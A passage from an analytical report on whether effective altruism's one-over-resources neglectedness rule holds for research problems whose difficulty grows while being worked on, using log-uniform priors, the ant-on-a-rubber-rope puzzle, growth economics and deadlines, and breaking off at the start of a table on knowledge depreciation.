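# Research problems that get harder while they are being worked on

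## The rule for a fixed target, and four ways a target can move

Funders and researchers often have to choose between problems without knowing how much work any of them will take. Nobody can say, even to the nearest factor of ten, what an economical fusion reactor will cost to develop, or how much of mathematicians' time a proof of the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) will take. One rule of thumb for such choices comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Under this one-over-resources rule, one more unit of work on a problem adds a chance of success proportional to 1/R, where R is all the work already done on it. So a year of research on a problem that has had 100 researcher-years of attention is worth a hundred times as much as a year on an otherwise identical problem that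 has had 10,000.

The rule assumes that a research problem is a fixed target, meaning that some definite amount of work would solve it and only the amount is unknown. But many problems change while people work on them. Bacteria evolve resistance to the drugs that kill them, attackers look for new ways into computers once the old ones close, and AI companies keep building more capable systems for safety researchers to deal with. Whether the rule still holds in such cases depends on how the target moves and which step of the rule's derivation the movement affects.

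### A threshold that nobody can see

The derivation comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), written when he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He gives each problem a difficulty, D, which is the amount of resources needed to solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing. When total spending reaches D, the whole problem is solved at once, and further spending adds nothing.

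Nobody knows beforehand where the jump is, so it makes sense to plot the chance that it lies below a given level of spending, which gives a smooth curve. The curve's shape depends on what people believe about D. Cotton-Barratt has in mind problems where they are unsure even of its order of magnitude. His rough test is that there should be no figure X for which they put more than 30% on D lying between X and 10X. Beliefs that vague form a broad, fairly smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. He proposes replacing the hump with a flat-topped box from a lower bound a to an upper bound b. This is a log-uniform prior, which gives each doubling of difficulty between a and b the same probability. He concedes that the box is never exactly right, but it makes the mathematics very short.

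Write w for the width of the box on the logarithmic scale, so that w = ln(b/a), and call it the log range. The chance that R units of work are enough is the share of the box that lies to the left of R:

chance of success by R = ln(R/a) / w, for R between a and b.

The slope of this curve is the chance that the next unit of work brings success:

marginal chance at R = 1 / (R × w).

The one-over-resources rule holds because beliefs about D are spread evenly across proportional steps. When the total is R, one more unit is a proportional step of size 1/R, which shrinks as R grows.

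Both formulas describe the view from the start, before anyone has tried. Suppose people have now spent R and would have noticed a success, and there has been none. Then D must be greater than R. They should cut off the part of the box to the left of R and scale up what remains, which held a probability of ln(b/R)/w. Dividing the marginal chance by that probability gives

marginal chance after failure up to R = 1 / (R × ln(b/R)).

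If a problem might need anywhere from one to a million researcher-years, then a = 1, b = 1,000,000, and the log range w is 13.8. Each factor of ten in difficulty has a probability of one in six, well below Cotton-Barratt's 30%. Each doubling of R adds ln 2/13.8, or 5.0 percentage points, to the chance of success, which is 50% by 1,000 researcher-years and 55% by 2,000. The table applies the three formulas to this case.

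| Researcher-years so far (R) | Chance of success by R | Chance that the next researcher-year succeeds, seen from the start | The same, after failure up to R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 724 in a million | 1,086 in a million |
| 1,000 | 50% | 72 in a million | 145 in a million |
| 2,000 | 55% | 36 in a million | 80 in a million |
| 10,000 | 67% | 7.2 in a million | 22 in a million |
| 100,000 | 83% | 0.7 in a million | 4.3 in a million |

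The third column follows the rule exactly, dropping tenfold whenever R grows tenfold. The last column drops more slowly. Between 100 and 10,000 researcher-years it falls by a factor of 50, not 100, because failure has ruled out the easy cases and brought the upper bound proportionally closer. Very near the top of the box, from about 368,000 researcher-years (worked out here from the third formula), the chance per unit starts to rise again, though this comes more from the box's sharp right-hand edge than from anything about research. Cotton-Barratt also considers a belief with no upper edge, the Pareto distribution, under which the chance after failure is a constant divided by R for every value of R. He finds the box easier to use because people can guess an upper bound more easily than the constant.

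The marginal chance depends on the width of the box as well as the position in it. A 2024 post, *beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, rederives the result to show that, with the amount of existing work held fixed, the marginal chance is inversely proportional to w. If the problem in the table could need at most 1,000 researcher-years, w would halve and each doubling of work would add 10 percentage points instead of 5. The post is aimed at people who make a single best guess at a problem's difficulty, expect the world to fall just short of it, and conclude that their own push will make the difference. When the possible difficulties span six factors of ten, that push very probably won't be what solves the problem.

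### From the rule to the neglectedness heuristic

A funder wants to know what a solution is worth as well as the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt's follow-up, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, also from 2014, multiplies the two. Somebody will probably solve a solvable problem eventually, so the paper counts the benefit B of having the answer a year earlier. The value of a further unit of work is then k × B/R, where k stands for everything else in the marginal chance. The terms B, k and 1/R correspond to scale, tractability and neglectedness, which the charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours were already using informally to compare causes.

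The neglectedness heuristic is therefore to prefer, other things equal, the problem that has received fewer resources. This would be weak advice if the other things usually differed more than R does. Cotton-Barratt answers that k depends on the upper bound only through a logarithm. If one problem's upper bound is a hundred times present spending and another's is a million times, this difference changes k by only a factor of three. Spending varies far more between problems. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and on efforts against factory farming at under $100 million.

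The 2022 post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose doubling the resources spent on an ordinary problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Few solvable problems are that hard. A problem ten times more tractable would almost certainly be solved by the next doubling, and such problems rarely remain unsolved.

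For a quick estimate, Cotton-Barratt replaces the running total with annual spending, assuming that funding grows steadily. In his fusion example, he guesses that spending is $5 billion a year, that a working technology would bring benefits of $1,000 billion a year, and that there is an even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. An extra dollar then returns about $22, which he treats as a reason to do a more careful calculation.

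### Where knowledge overrides the rule

The log-uniform prior expresses ignorance. It doesn't describe a mechanism by which research gets harder, so anyone who knows something about how a particular problem is structured should use that knowledge instead. A commenter under the 2022 post on tractability gives the COVID-19 vaccine as an example. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, so the rule implies that the first few million dollars were extraordinarily valuable. But going from $1 million to $2 million could not by itself get a vaccine to billions of people, whereas going from $100 billion to $200 billion might. Early money could still help by attracting later money, but in this case the later money was coming anyway.

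Cotton-Barratt describes two general exceptions of this sort. A job may combine an unknown part with a predictable part that requires 1,000 units. No investment below 1,000 can then succeed, and the chances of success may be concentrated just above it. Or people may already know a slow, sure method that requires 100,000 units. Their belief about the problem's difficulty then has a spike there, and the chance of success per unit jumps as investment approaches it. In a reply to a reader under a repost of *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, he adds that the model assumes the task is possible, and that if that is uncertain, one should multiply the model's answer by the probability that it is.

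Donny Feng uses solar power as an example of returns that follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first and then steep. Solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity, and Feng places it at the start of the steep part. By the heuristic, though, current spending is a reason to look elsewhere, since investment in renewable energy, most of it solar, reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025.

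*Against neglectedness* raises the deeper objection that the heuristic does not apply to causes where progress does little good until everything comes together at the end. Cotton-Barratt's model fits that description exactly, since work in it has no value until it reaches the threshold. The objection is right about a railway, whose cost engineers can estimate to within a factor of two or three. Half a railway carries nobody, and the money that finishes the line is worth more than the money that starts it. The objection is much weaker for a problem whose difficulty could lie anywhere across six orders of magnitude, because any unit of work might be the one that solves it. Returns diminish in this model only because the difficulty is uncertain.

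The reason a problem has been neglected also matters. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons, such as not caring about the people affected. If they stayed away because they looked into the problem and saw no way to make progress, a small R is evidence of a large D.

### The two premises at stake

These exceptions all change what people know about D, but not D itself. Cotton-Barratt calls a fixed difficulty a simplification because resources are not all alike and researchers can be lucky or unlucky, but he expects neither to change the picture much. Luck of that kind scatters outcomes around a threshold, but the 2014 derivation has no term for a threshold that rises while people are working towards it.

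His other premise is that the problem needs solving only once. Research questions are his central example, since finding an answer the first time may take a colossal effort and finding it again takes none. The formulas therefore cover only the work up to the first solution. If that solution can later stop being an answer, they leave out the further work needed.

The formulas also don't account for when the work is done. A thousand people working for one year and ten people working for a century both make R = 1,000, and the model gives both the same 50%. That is reasonable for a fixed target, since a result from decades ago still counts in full. If the target moves, the slow team's early work may count for less as the problem changes. The relevant quantity is then effective effort, meaning past and present work weighted by how much it still counts towards the current problem, and it can be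 much smaller than R.

More recent theory also keeps the target fixed. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models a solver who pays to think up approaches, each either sound or flawed, and divides effort among them. The problem is either easy or hard, and this difficulty is fixed at the outset and determines how quickly a sound approach produces a breakthrough. Because the solver doesn't know the difficulty, failure may mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. If the solver did know, the best policy would be to try approaches one at a time and never go back. Without that knowledge, it is better to return to abandoned approaches, because failure on a second approach makes it more likely that the first was sound but slow. Wu closes with three directions for future research. One is competition among several solvers whose searches overlap. The other two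 would let the target move, either because the solver's own actions change how hard the remaining problem is or because the environment responds strategically.

### Four kinds of motion

A moving target is a problem whose required effort changes while people work on it. It helps to sort these problems by what causes the change. The classification below is this report's own, derived from the premises of the 2014 model, though Wu's last two suggestions overlap with the fourth kind.

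- *Growth at its own pace*: the required effort rises with the calendar, whatever the solvers do. A team moving a company's software to a new programming language has this problem if other departments keep adding code to the old version.
- *Yearly upkeep*: some effort goes each year into keeping the problem from getting worse, and only what is left over counts as progress. Wheat breeders have to replace the disease resistance that new strains of fungus have overcome before they can raise yields.
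- *Solutions that wear out*: people solve the problem, and later the solution stops working. Antibiotics do this as resistant bacteria spread.
- *Opponents who respond*: the required effort rises because the solvers' effort does. When the defenders of a computer network close one way in, attackers put more work into finding another.

These categories overlap. A wheat variety losing its resistance is a case of upkeep if the question is how much effort a breeding programme needs each year to stay level, and a case of wear-out if the question is how long one success will last. Upkeep is measured in effort per year, and wear-out as a rate (delta), the fraction of solutions, or of the value of past work, that disappears each year.

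The distinction between growth and response matters more. Doubling the migration team in the software example does not change how fast other departments write code, but doubling the defence in the network example may make attackers try harder. The response elasticity (alpha) measures this effect as the percentage by which difficulty rises when the solver's effort rises by one per cent. An alpha of zero means that opponents do not respond to the solver's effort.

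### Targets that only seem to move

A problem can look harder every year without changing. In the example with a = 1 and b = 1,000,000, the median estimate of difficulty starts at 1,000 researcher-years. After 1,000 researcher-years of failure, the possible range is 1,000 to 1,000,000 and the median is about 31,600. After 100,000 researcher-years, the median is about 316,000 (both medians are calculated here as the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale). Someone who recorded expert opinion along the way would see the estimated difficulty rise more than three hundredfold, even though D did not change.

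The same thing happens in Wu's model. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the solver starts with even odds that the problem is hard. Putting the example's numbers into the paper's formulas gives a 60% probability of a hard problem when the solver first gives up on an approach, and 69% after the solver has failed for equally long on a second. Only the solver's belief has changed, and the formulas for a fixed target already account for that through the term ln(b/R), so this kind of discouragement is no reason to abandon the one-over-resources rule.

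A whole field can also seem to be getting harder when none of its problems has changed. In his essays on the law of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt considers an area with many separate problems, each of fixed difficulty. Researchers tend to solve the easy ones first, so the next is usually harder than the last. In one of his toy fields, which has a hundred problems, each is 5% harder than the one before, so the last is 125 times as hard as the first. He gives new drugs in the United States as a possible real example. The number of approvals has grown roughly linearly while the resources going into research grew exponentially, though he says it is unclear how much of this comes from using up the easy discoveries. A rise in the resources needed per discovery is therefore not enough to show whether a target is moving.

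People also redefine the problem. Another commenter under the 2022 post suspects that we define problems so that they are always mostly unsolved. Fewer than one person in ten is undernourished, yet hardly anyone describes world hunger as more than 90% solved. If people raise the standard for success after every success, the amount left to do can stay the same for decades just because the definition keeps changing.

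Unlike in all of these cases, a problem has really become harder if work that would have solved it at the start would not solve it today, with the problem as originally stated and the same standard for success. Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than three centuries, but it did not become harder in this sense, because a valid proof from the first of those centuries would still be valid now. Treating a bacterial infection can become harder, since an antibiotic that cured it fifty years ago may do nothing against the strains of the same bacterium that circulate today.

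## Difficulty that grows at its own pace

The software migration is a simple example of a target that grows at its own pace. The team can only guess how many engineer-years the job would have taken on the first day, and every month other departments add code that makes it larger. AI safety researchers are in the same position if AI companies would advance at the same pace whatever the researchers did.

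To describe problems like this, write the difficulty at time t as

D(t) = D0 × G(t),

where D0 is the unknown difficulty at the start and G(t) is a growth factor that begins at 1 and does not depend on anyone's work on the problem. Most of the arithmetic below uses exponential growth, G(t) = e^(gt), with g = 0.25 a year. Difficulty then rises by 28% a year and doubles every 2.8 years. The programme starts from nothing and spends r = 100 researcher-years each year. Beliefs about D0 are those of the earlier example, with a = 1, b = 1,000,000 and w = 13.8.

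Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* lists relaxing the model's assumptions as future work, but no published derivation appears to combine a growing threshold with uncertainty about where it started. The formulas in this section are therefore derived here from stated premises, except where a source is named. The closest published work is a puzzle about an ant on a rubber rope and a family of economic models in which research gets harder over time.

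### Multiplying the difficulty by a known factor

The simplest case is a single jump. Somebody multiplies the difficulty by a known factor m, perhaps because the company has bought a competitor with its own old software. If D0 lay between a and b, the new difficulty lies between ma and mb. The ratio of the two bounds is still b/a, so the box has slid to the right on the logarithmic scale without getting wider or lower. The chance that R units of work are enough becomes

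chance of success by R = ln(R/a)/w − ln(m)/w.

The second term is a fixed penalty that does not depend on R, so the slope is still 1/(R × w). With m = 8, a programme of 1,000 researcher-years has a 35% chance of success instead of 50%. Doubling the researcher-years still adds 5 percentage points.

An eightfold increase in difficulty makes the whole undertaking much less promising but, judged from the start, does not reduce the value of the next unit of work. For a programme that has already failed up to R, the formula changes because the upper bound is now further away. At R = 1,000, the chance that the next researcher-year succeeds drops from 145 in a million to 111 in a million.

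The same reasoning covers growth that goes on throughout the work, provided that the whole programme changes in size. Take any schedule of spending and multiply every year's amount by the same number, s. G stays as it was. Let M be the highest effective effort that the original schedule ever reaches, measured against the problem's original size. If doubling all the work doubles its effect, the enlarged programme reaches s × M, and

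chance of success = ln(sM/a) / w.

Each doubling of s adds 5 points, as it would for a fixed target. Growth changes only M. This holds even if the growth rate is unknown. If g might be 0.1 or 0.5, M differs between the two cases, but doubling s adds 5 points in both, and therefore 5 points on average.

That is good news for a funder choosing how large a programme to set up. It is less useful to one setting next year's budget for an existing programme, because nobody can double what was spent five years ago. This second funder needs to know how much the old work still contributes.

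### Old work that keeps its absolute amount

Suppose the migration team rewrites files by hand. Ten thousand rewritten files stay rewritten, but they make up a shrinking share of the code as the other departments keep writing. The team finishes when its total work R(t) first reaches D0 × G(t), which is when the effective effort, R(t)/G(t), reaches D0.

With constant spending, R = rt and

R/G = r × t × e^(−gt).

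The ratio rises at first because the second year of work doubles the total while difficulty grows by only 28%. By the tenth year the ratio is falling, because that year adds only 11% to the total and difficulty still grows by 28%. The ratio peaks at r/(eg), where e ≈ 2.718, when the two growth rates are equal at t = 1/g. In the example, the peak is 147 researcher-years in year 4, which gives a 36% chance of success. The table compares this with a fixed target and with the other assumption about old work, which the next part explains.

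| Years of work | Chance of success by then, fixed target | Growing target, old work keeps its absolute amount | Growing target, old work keeps its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 31.5% | 32.4% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 34.7% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 43.4% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 8 | 48.4% | 36.1% | 42.3% |
| 20 | 55.0% | 36.1% | 43.3% |

By year 10 the team has done 1,000 researcher-years of work and R/G has dropped to 82. The team is further from finishing than it was in year 4, although it has done two and a half times as much work. If the problem had required an effective effort of only 82, the team would have finished it during the second year.

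Doubling r from the beginning raises the peak of R/G to 294 and the chance of success by the usual 5 points, to 41%. It doesn't change the date of the peak, which depends only on g. After year 4, a small addition to the budget doesn't improve the chance of success. A large one may, but only once R/G passes its earlier peak. At the original r, the total in year 8 is 800 researcher-years, and R/G would match that peak only at a total of 1,087, so the first 287 researcher-years of an emergency effort add nothing to the chance of success. By year 20 the gap is about 19,800 researcher-years.

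Speed matters a great deal here, unlike with a fixed target. Against a fixed target, the thousand people working for one year and the ten working for a century each had a 50% chance of success. Now the thousand have a 48% chance and the ten have a 19% chance, all of which they gain in the first four years.

### Old work that keeps its share, and the ant on the rubber rope

The migration team might instead write a program that translates old code automatically. If its rules can handle a tenth of the existing code, and new code resembles the old, they will go on handling a tenth of it however much the other departments write. Old work then stretches along with the problem. A researcher-year at time t completes a fraction 1/(D0 × G(t)) of the job, and the team keeps that fraction for good. It finishes when the fractions add up to 1, which happens when

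the integral of r/G over time = D0.

The left-hand side is the effective effort under this assumption. With constant spending and exponential growth in difficulty, it equals (r/g) × (1 − e^(−gt)), which approaches but never reaches r/g. In the example, the ceiling is 400 researcher-years and the chance of success tends to 43%. Even an endless programme would achieve no more on this problem than four years of the same spending would on one of fixed difficulty. If old work keeps only its absolute amount, that falls to about a year and a half.

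Each year's work counts for less than the last, though further work never becomes useless. Judged from the start, one extra researcher-year adds 181 in a million to the eventual chance of success if it is spent immediately, 67 in a million if it is spent in year 4, and 15 in a million if it is spent in year 10.

This equation also describes a well-known puzzle. *The "Ant on a Rubber Rope" Paradox* (Hsiao, 2021) analyses a version in which an ant crawls at one centimetre a second along a rope one kilometre long, and after every second the rope stretches by another kilometre. The ant eventually reaches the end, though this seems impossible. The rope stretches behind the ant as well as in front of it, so the ant never loses any of the fraction it has covered. It covers 1/100,000 of the rope in the first second, half that fraction in the next, a third of it in the one after, and so on. The sum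 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so the fractions eventually add up to the whole rope.

In *bug on band*, Gottlieb solves the puzzle for any crawling speed and any pattern of stretching. The crawler arrives when the ratio of its speed to the band's length, integrated over time, reaches 1. Replacing the speed with research spending and the length with D0 × G(t) gives the condition for success stated above.

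The ant is guaranteed to reach the end of the rope, but it can take extremely long. For a rope that stretches steadily, Montana State University's *Bug on a rubber band* gives an arrival time that rises exponentially with the ratio of stretching speed to crawling speed. Hsiao's ant would need roughly e^100,000 seconds, a number with more than 43,000 digits. Research on a steadily growing problem has the same trouble at less extreme scales. Suppose difficulty rises each year by a quarter of its original amount, with no compounding, and effort is again 100 researcher-years a year. A problem with D0 = 1,000 then takes 45 years instead of the 10 it would take if its difficulty stayed fixed, and one with D0 = 10,000 takes about 290 billion years instead of 100.

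Hsiao also proves that the ant arrives with probability one when its steps and the stretches are random, as long as each kind is independent, always positive and has a constant finite average. Alternating good and bad years of research would therefore not by themselves prevent researchers from eventually solving a problem that grows steadily on average.

Exponential stretching does change it, because the fractions now shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. The crawler arrives only if r/g is greater than D0. Cosmologists use the same test to decide whether light from a distant event can ever reach an observer. According to *Accelerating Universe and Event Horizon*, there is a horizon beyond which light never arrives if the integral of one over the size of the universe, over all future time, is finite. *Particle Physics and Inflationary Cosmology* gives an example of each case. A flat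 universe whose size grows as time to the power two-thirds has no such horizon, but in one that expands exponentially, an observer sees only events closer than the speed of light divided by the expansion rate. The research counterpart of that distance is r/g. If a problem's initial difficulty is greater than r/g, the programme will never solve it at its present level of spending.

The ant's progress depends entirely on keeping the share of the distance it has already covered. A runner chasing a finishing line that moves away along a road keeps only the absolute distance covered, and catches the line only by running faster than it moves. With the same steady growth as before, R/G reaches at most 400, and the team never solves a problem whose D0 is higher than that.

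Most real programmes probably produce work of both kinds. If half of every researcher-year's output grows with the problem and half stays fixed, effective effort in the exponential example peaks at 227 in year 8, which gives a 39% chance of success. The two pure cases give 36% and 43%, a difference of exactly 1/w. The choice of assumption therefore only modestly affects the overall chance of success, but it greatly affects whether there is any point in continuing after the first few years.

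### What one more year's budget buys

For a programme that is already under way, the useful quantity is the chance of success per year, given that there has been no success so far. Assume again that old work keeps its absolute amount. Total work grows at the proportional rate r/R, where r is current spending, and difficulty grows at g, so effective effort R/G grows at r/R minus g. While R/G is at its highest level yet, this growth carries it into a part of the box that nobody has tested. The probability covered per year is (r/R − g)/w. Failure so far leaves a probability of ln(bG/R)/w in the rest of the box. Dividing the first by the second gives

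chance of success per year after failure = (r/R − g) / ln(bG/R).

The chance is zero if r/R is below g, or while R/G is recovering from a slump and has not passed its old record.

In the example, the rate is 7.9% a year at the end of year 1, 2.8% at the end of year 2 and 0.9% at the end of year 3, and it reaches zero in year 4. With a fixed target, the rates at the end of years 1 to 4 would have been 10.9%, 5.9%, 4.1% and 3.2%. The logarithm underneath hardly changes over this period, so nearly all of the difference comes from subtracting g.

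Because of the subtraction, part of every budget does nothing to raise the chance of immediate success. At the end of year 3 the team has done 300 researcher-years of work, and it must add more at a rate of 75 a year to stop R/G from falling. Only the remaining 25 a year raise R/G. An extra researcher-year adds nothing to the chance of immediate success below the break-even rate of 75, but above it adds 376 in a million, not far below the 411 in a million for a fixed target. So the one-over-resources rule can work for the size of a programme and still be badly wrong for a single year's budget.

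The neglectedness heuristic can also put two programmes in the wrong order. Suppose two problems have the same range of possible difficulties, both grow at g = 0.25, and R/G is at its record level in each. The first has had 500 researcher-years of work and gets 100 a year. The second has had 10,000 and gets 5,000 a year. The heuristic favours the first by about twenty to one. But the first programme needs 125 a year to keep up with the growing difficulty, so one more researcher-year there achieves nothing, while the second needs only 2,500 and gets twice that. Dividing past work by the current annual amount gives a quick check. The result is the number of years it would take to repeat all the work so far at the present pace, which is five for the first programme and two for the second. If that number is more than 1/g, here four years, the programme's total work is growing more slowly than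 the problem's difficulty.

Money spent while a programme is falling behind may still prove useful. Under this assumption old work keeps its absolute amount, so if a later surge in funding raises R/G to a new record, the earlier work counts in full towards the total. The case for continuing a stagnant programme therefore depends on that surge, and anyone who makes the case should have some reason to expect it.

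If old work keeps its share, effective effort never falls and there is no break-even level. The chance per year still falls, from 1.8% at the end of year 4 to 0.3% at the end of year 10.

### Spending that grows as well

Many research fields get more funding as their problems become more pressing. Suppose funding initially pays for 100 researcher-years a year and grows exponentially at a rate h, while difficulty still grows at g = 0.25.

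| Growth rate of spending (h) | Old work keeps its absolute amount | Old work keeps its share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Peaks at 36% in year 4 | Tends to 43% |
| 0.15 | Peaks at 39% in year 6 | Tends to 50% |
| 0.25 | Tends to 43% | No ceiling; passes 50% in year 10 |
| 0.35 | No ceiling; passes 50% in year 13 | No ceiling; passes 50% in year 7 |

When spending grows more slowly than difficulty, the programme has a ceiling under either assumption. If old work keeps its share, the ceiling on effective effort is 100/(g − h), which rises steeply as h approaches g. When the two rates are equal, work that keeps its share accumulates at 100 effective researcher-years a year, as if the target were fixed and spending constant, but work that keeps only its absolute amount comes no closer than r/g, the same 400 as before.

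Once spending grows faster than difficulty, effective effort eventually grows at the rate h − g, and the chance of success rises by (h − g)/w a year. With h = 0.35, the budget grows by 42% a year and the chance of success rises by 0.7 percentage points a year. Starting at twice the scale still adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success at any given date, and it reaches every later level of confidence about seven years sooner, since ln 2/(h − g) = 6.9.

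No programme can keep growing this fast for long. At h = 0.35, a hundred researchers become a million in 26 years. By then the chance of success is 69% if old work keeps its share and 60% if it does not, but the field would run short of people to hire well before that. When spending appears to be outpacing difficulty, it can usually do so for only a decade or two, so where the programme stands when funding levels off matters more than the growth rates before then.

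Economists have studied this kind of race across whole economies. Segerstrom (1998), in *Endogenous Growth without Scale Effects*, sought to explain why patenting had stayed roughly constant for thirty years while employment in research and development had risen sharply. In his model, innovations arrive at a rate proportional to the number of researchers divided by an index of research difficulty. Dinopoulos and Şener (2007), in *New Directions in Schumpeterian Growth Theory*, survey his model and its successors. In one group of these models, difficulty rises in step with population, because a larger population supports more kinds of product and each kind needs its own researchers. A steady rate of innovation then requires the number of researchers to grow as fast as the population.

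These models are closely related to a threshold of unknown height. Adding up the arrival rate over time gives the integral of researchers divided by difficulty, which is the effective effort of the rubber rope, apart from a constant. If K is that sum, the chance of at least one innovation is 1 − e^(−K). With constant research and exponentially growing difficulty, K stays finite, so the innovation may never come. The returns to scale differ because the constant in the arrival rate fixes how much work an innovation takes on average, while the log-uniform prior leaves that open across six factors of ten. When K is small, doubling research nearly doubles the chance of success, whereas under the log-uniform prior it adds 5 percentage points.

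Research drives up Segerstrom's own index, so it does not grow at its own pace. Li (1998), in *Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects*, a comment with the same title as the paper it criticises, objects that the index rises with the amount of research whether or not the research succeeds, so years of failure make an identical project more difficult. Li calls this counterfactual and argues that difficult projects cause failures, rather than the reverse. His alternative index rises only after successes. The objection matters when estimating G from experience, because a long run of failures can come from a problem that was very difficult from the start and has not become any harder.

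Measurements of the race for the economy as a whole are hard to use for the same reason. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) starts from the fact that research employment in the United States had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. An article from MIT Sloan reports a later estimate by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. That would correspond to a g of about 0.05. But in Kortum's model, breakthroughs become rarer because technology has already advanced, so past research raises the difficulty, and each new breakthrough is a new problem. The figures therefore illustrate the need for ever more researchers to get steady results, but they don't provide a growth rate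 for any single problem.

The pattern itself is also in dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) reports on a new 45-year record of patenting by all US firms. Patents per unit of research input have been rising, and patenting shows no systematic long-run decline once the researchers control for inputs. Patents are a loose measure of ideas, since firms can become more willing to file them, but the result makes it harder to treat slow economic growth as proof that research problems are getting more difficult.

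### When effective effort leaves the range

All of these results assume that effective effort ends up between a and b. Above b, success is certain in the model, and a larger programme only brings it sooner. With constant spending and g = 0.25, reaching b would take about 680,000 researchers if old work keeps its absolute amount and at least 250,000 if it keeps its share, so this case is relevant to few programmes.

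The lower bound is a more practical concern. Suppose everyone agrees that the problem needs between 1,000 and a billion researcher-years at its original size. The range is as wide as before, so w is still 13.8. If the target were fixed, a team of 100 would reach the lower bound after ten years, and every further doubling of its total work would add 5 percentage points to its chance of success. But because the target grows, the team's effective effort peaks at 147 researcher-years, which is too low to ever succeed. The team would need to be 6.8 times as large to have any chance, or 2.5 times as large if old work keeps its share.

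In that region, concentrating money on one problem works better than spreading it. Fourteen teams of 100, each working on a different problem of this sort and keeping only the absolute amount of their old work, have no chance of solving any. A single team of 1,400 working on one of the problems has a 5% chance. The sharp edge exaggerates the contrast, since real beliefs about difficulty tail off gradually and a small team would have some slight chance. But on the rising side of such a hump, each doubling of the team adds more than the one before, so the one-over-resources rule understates the value of growth in teams that are too small for a fast-growing problem.

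## Can the target be treated as fixed at a deadline?

Defenders of the one-over-resources rule can reply that many growing problems come with a deadline. Suppose the company in the software example will switch off its old servers on a fixed date, T. The migration team needs a complete new version on that day and gains nothing by finishing early. A late version is useless. The amount of code in year 3 or year 7 then matters only through its effect on the amount at T.

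The difficulty on that date, D(T), is a single unknown number, which is what the rule was made for. Like the single jump in difficulty described earlier, growth by a factor G(T) slides the box of possible values upward and leaves its log range, w, unchanged. Write R for all the relevant work that people will have done by T. Then

chance of success at T = ln(R/a)/w − ln(G(T))/w

marginal chance = 1 / (R × w).

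With the earlier figures (100 researcher-years a year, g = 0.25 and an initial difficulty between 1 and 1,000,000) and a deadline in year 10, the team has a 32% chance of success, compared with 50% against a fixed target. An extra researcher-year adds 72 in a million to the chance of success in both cases. (Calculations here and below are this report's own unless a source is named.) Without a deadline, an extra researcher-year in year 10 would have added nothing, because the team's best chance came in year 4. The deadline makes that earlier chance irrelevant, because a version that covered all the code in year 4 would not cover the code in year 10.

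As before, nobody needs to know the growth rate. It also doesn't matter when people do the work, as long as all of it is equally relevant at the end. If nobody can test a solution before T, there are no failures to learn from, so the formula for the view from the start applies until the deadline.

A deadline does change the meaning of R. In the original rule, R counts the work done so far, but with a deadline it also includes the work people will do before T. Suppose two problems have the same range of possible difficulties and the same deadline. The first has had 100 researcher-years of work and will have had 10,000 by the deadline, because a large government programme is about to start. The second has had 1,000 and will have had 2,000. The first looks ten times as promising if R counts only past work, but the second is five times as promising if R is the total at the deadline.

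### Which work still counts

Work done decades before a deadline may turn out to address the wrong problem. Each researcher-year therefore counts toward R with a weight n, based on how relevant it turns out to be at T, and adds n/(R × w) to the chance of success.

In a 2014 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord described what raises or lowers this weight for work on existential risks, such as human extinction. The main discount is what he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may later learn that the danger lay in another part of AI, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later tools might also have made the work easier. Ord thinks it quite plausible that doing research on a specific risk now has less than a tenth of the expected value of doing it later.

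Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Money, political influence and trained people remain mostly relevant because they can go towards whatever the final steps turn out to be. Correcting a field's direction sooner prevents more wasted effort. An early hour of recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of later work, at least until the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so it can't all wait until the last year. Ord is least sure of this last effect, because the business examples he knows suggest starting only a couple of years ahead.

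He suggests that early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. If so, its value differs from that of early research on a specific risk by a factor of 100. Crowding differs by the same factor between a field with 100 researcher-years behind it and one with 10,000, so the kind of work can matter as much as the choice of problem.

Vladimir Nesov's post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* gives a reason to discount unfinished research less steeply. If AI systems start doing safety research themselves, people could use even a very incomplete research agenda to direct that work. Without an agenda, people would have to rely more on the systems' own judgment. An agenda that human researchers could not complete for decades might therefore still be useful by an early deadline.

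### Knowledge that goes stale

Research can become less relevant over time. Economists have to account for this when they value the research that firms have paid for, and *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, 2007) describes the usual method. Each year's stock of knowledge is the previous year's stock, minus a fraction δ of it (the wear-out rate), plus new research spending. If spending stays constant at r, the stock settles at r/δ. If spending grows at a rate h, the stock is roughly current spending divided by δ + h.

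A field that has had 20 full-time researchers for 50 years has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years of work. At δ = 0.15 its effective stock is only 133, and nearly half of that comes from the last four years. The field is therefore much less crowded than the 1,000 total suggests, and a fresh researcher-year is worth seven and a half times as much. The table shows the effect of other values of δ, assuming that the deadline is at the end of the fiftieth year and that D(T) could lie anywhere from 1 to 1,000,000.

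| Share lost each year (δ) | Effective stock at the deadline | Chance of success | Added by one researcher-year in the final year | Added by one researcher-year ten years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 50% | 72 in a million | 72 in a million |
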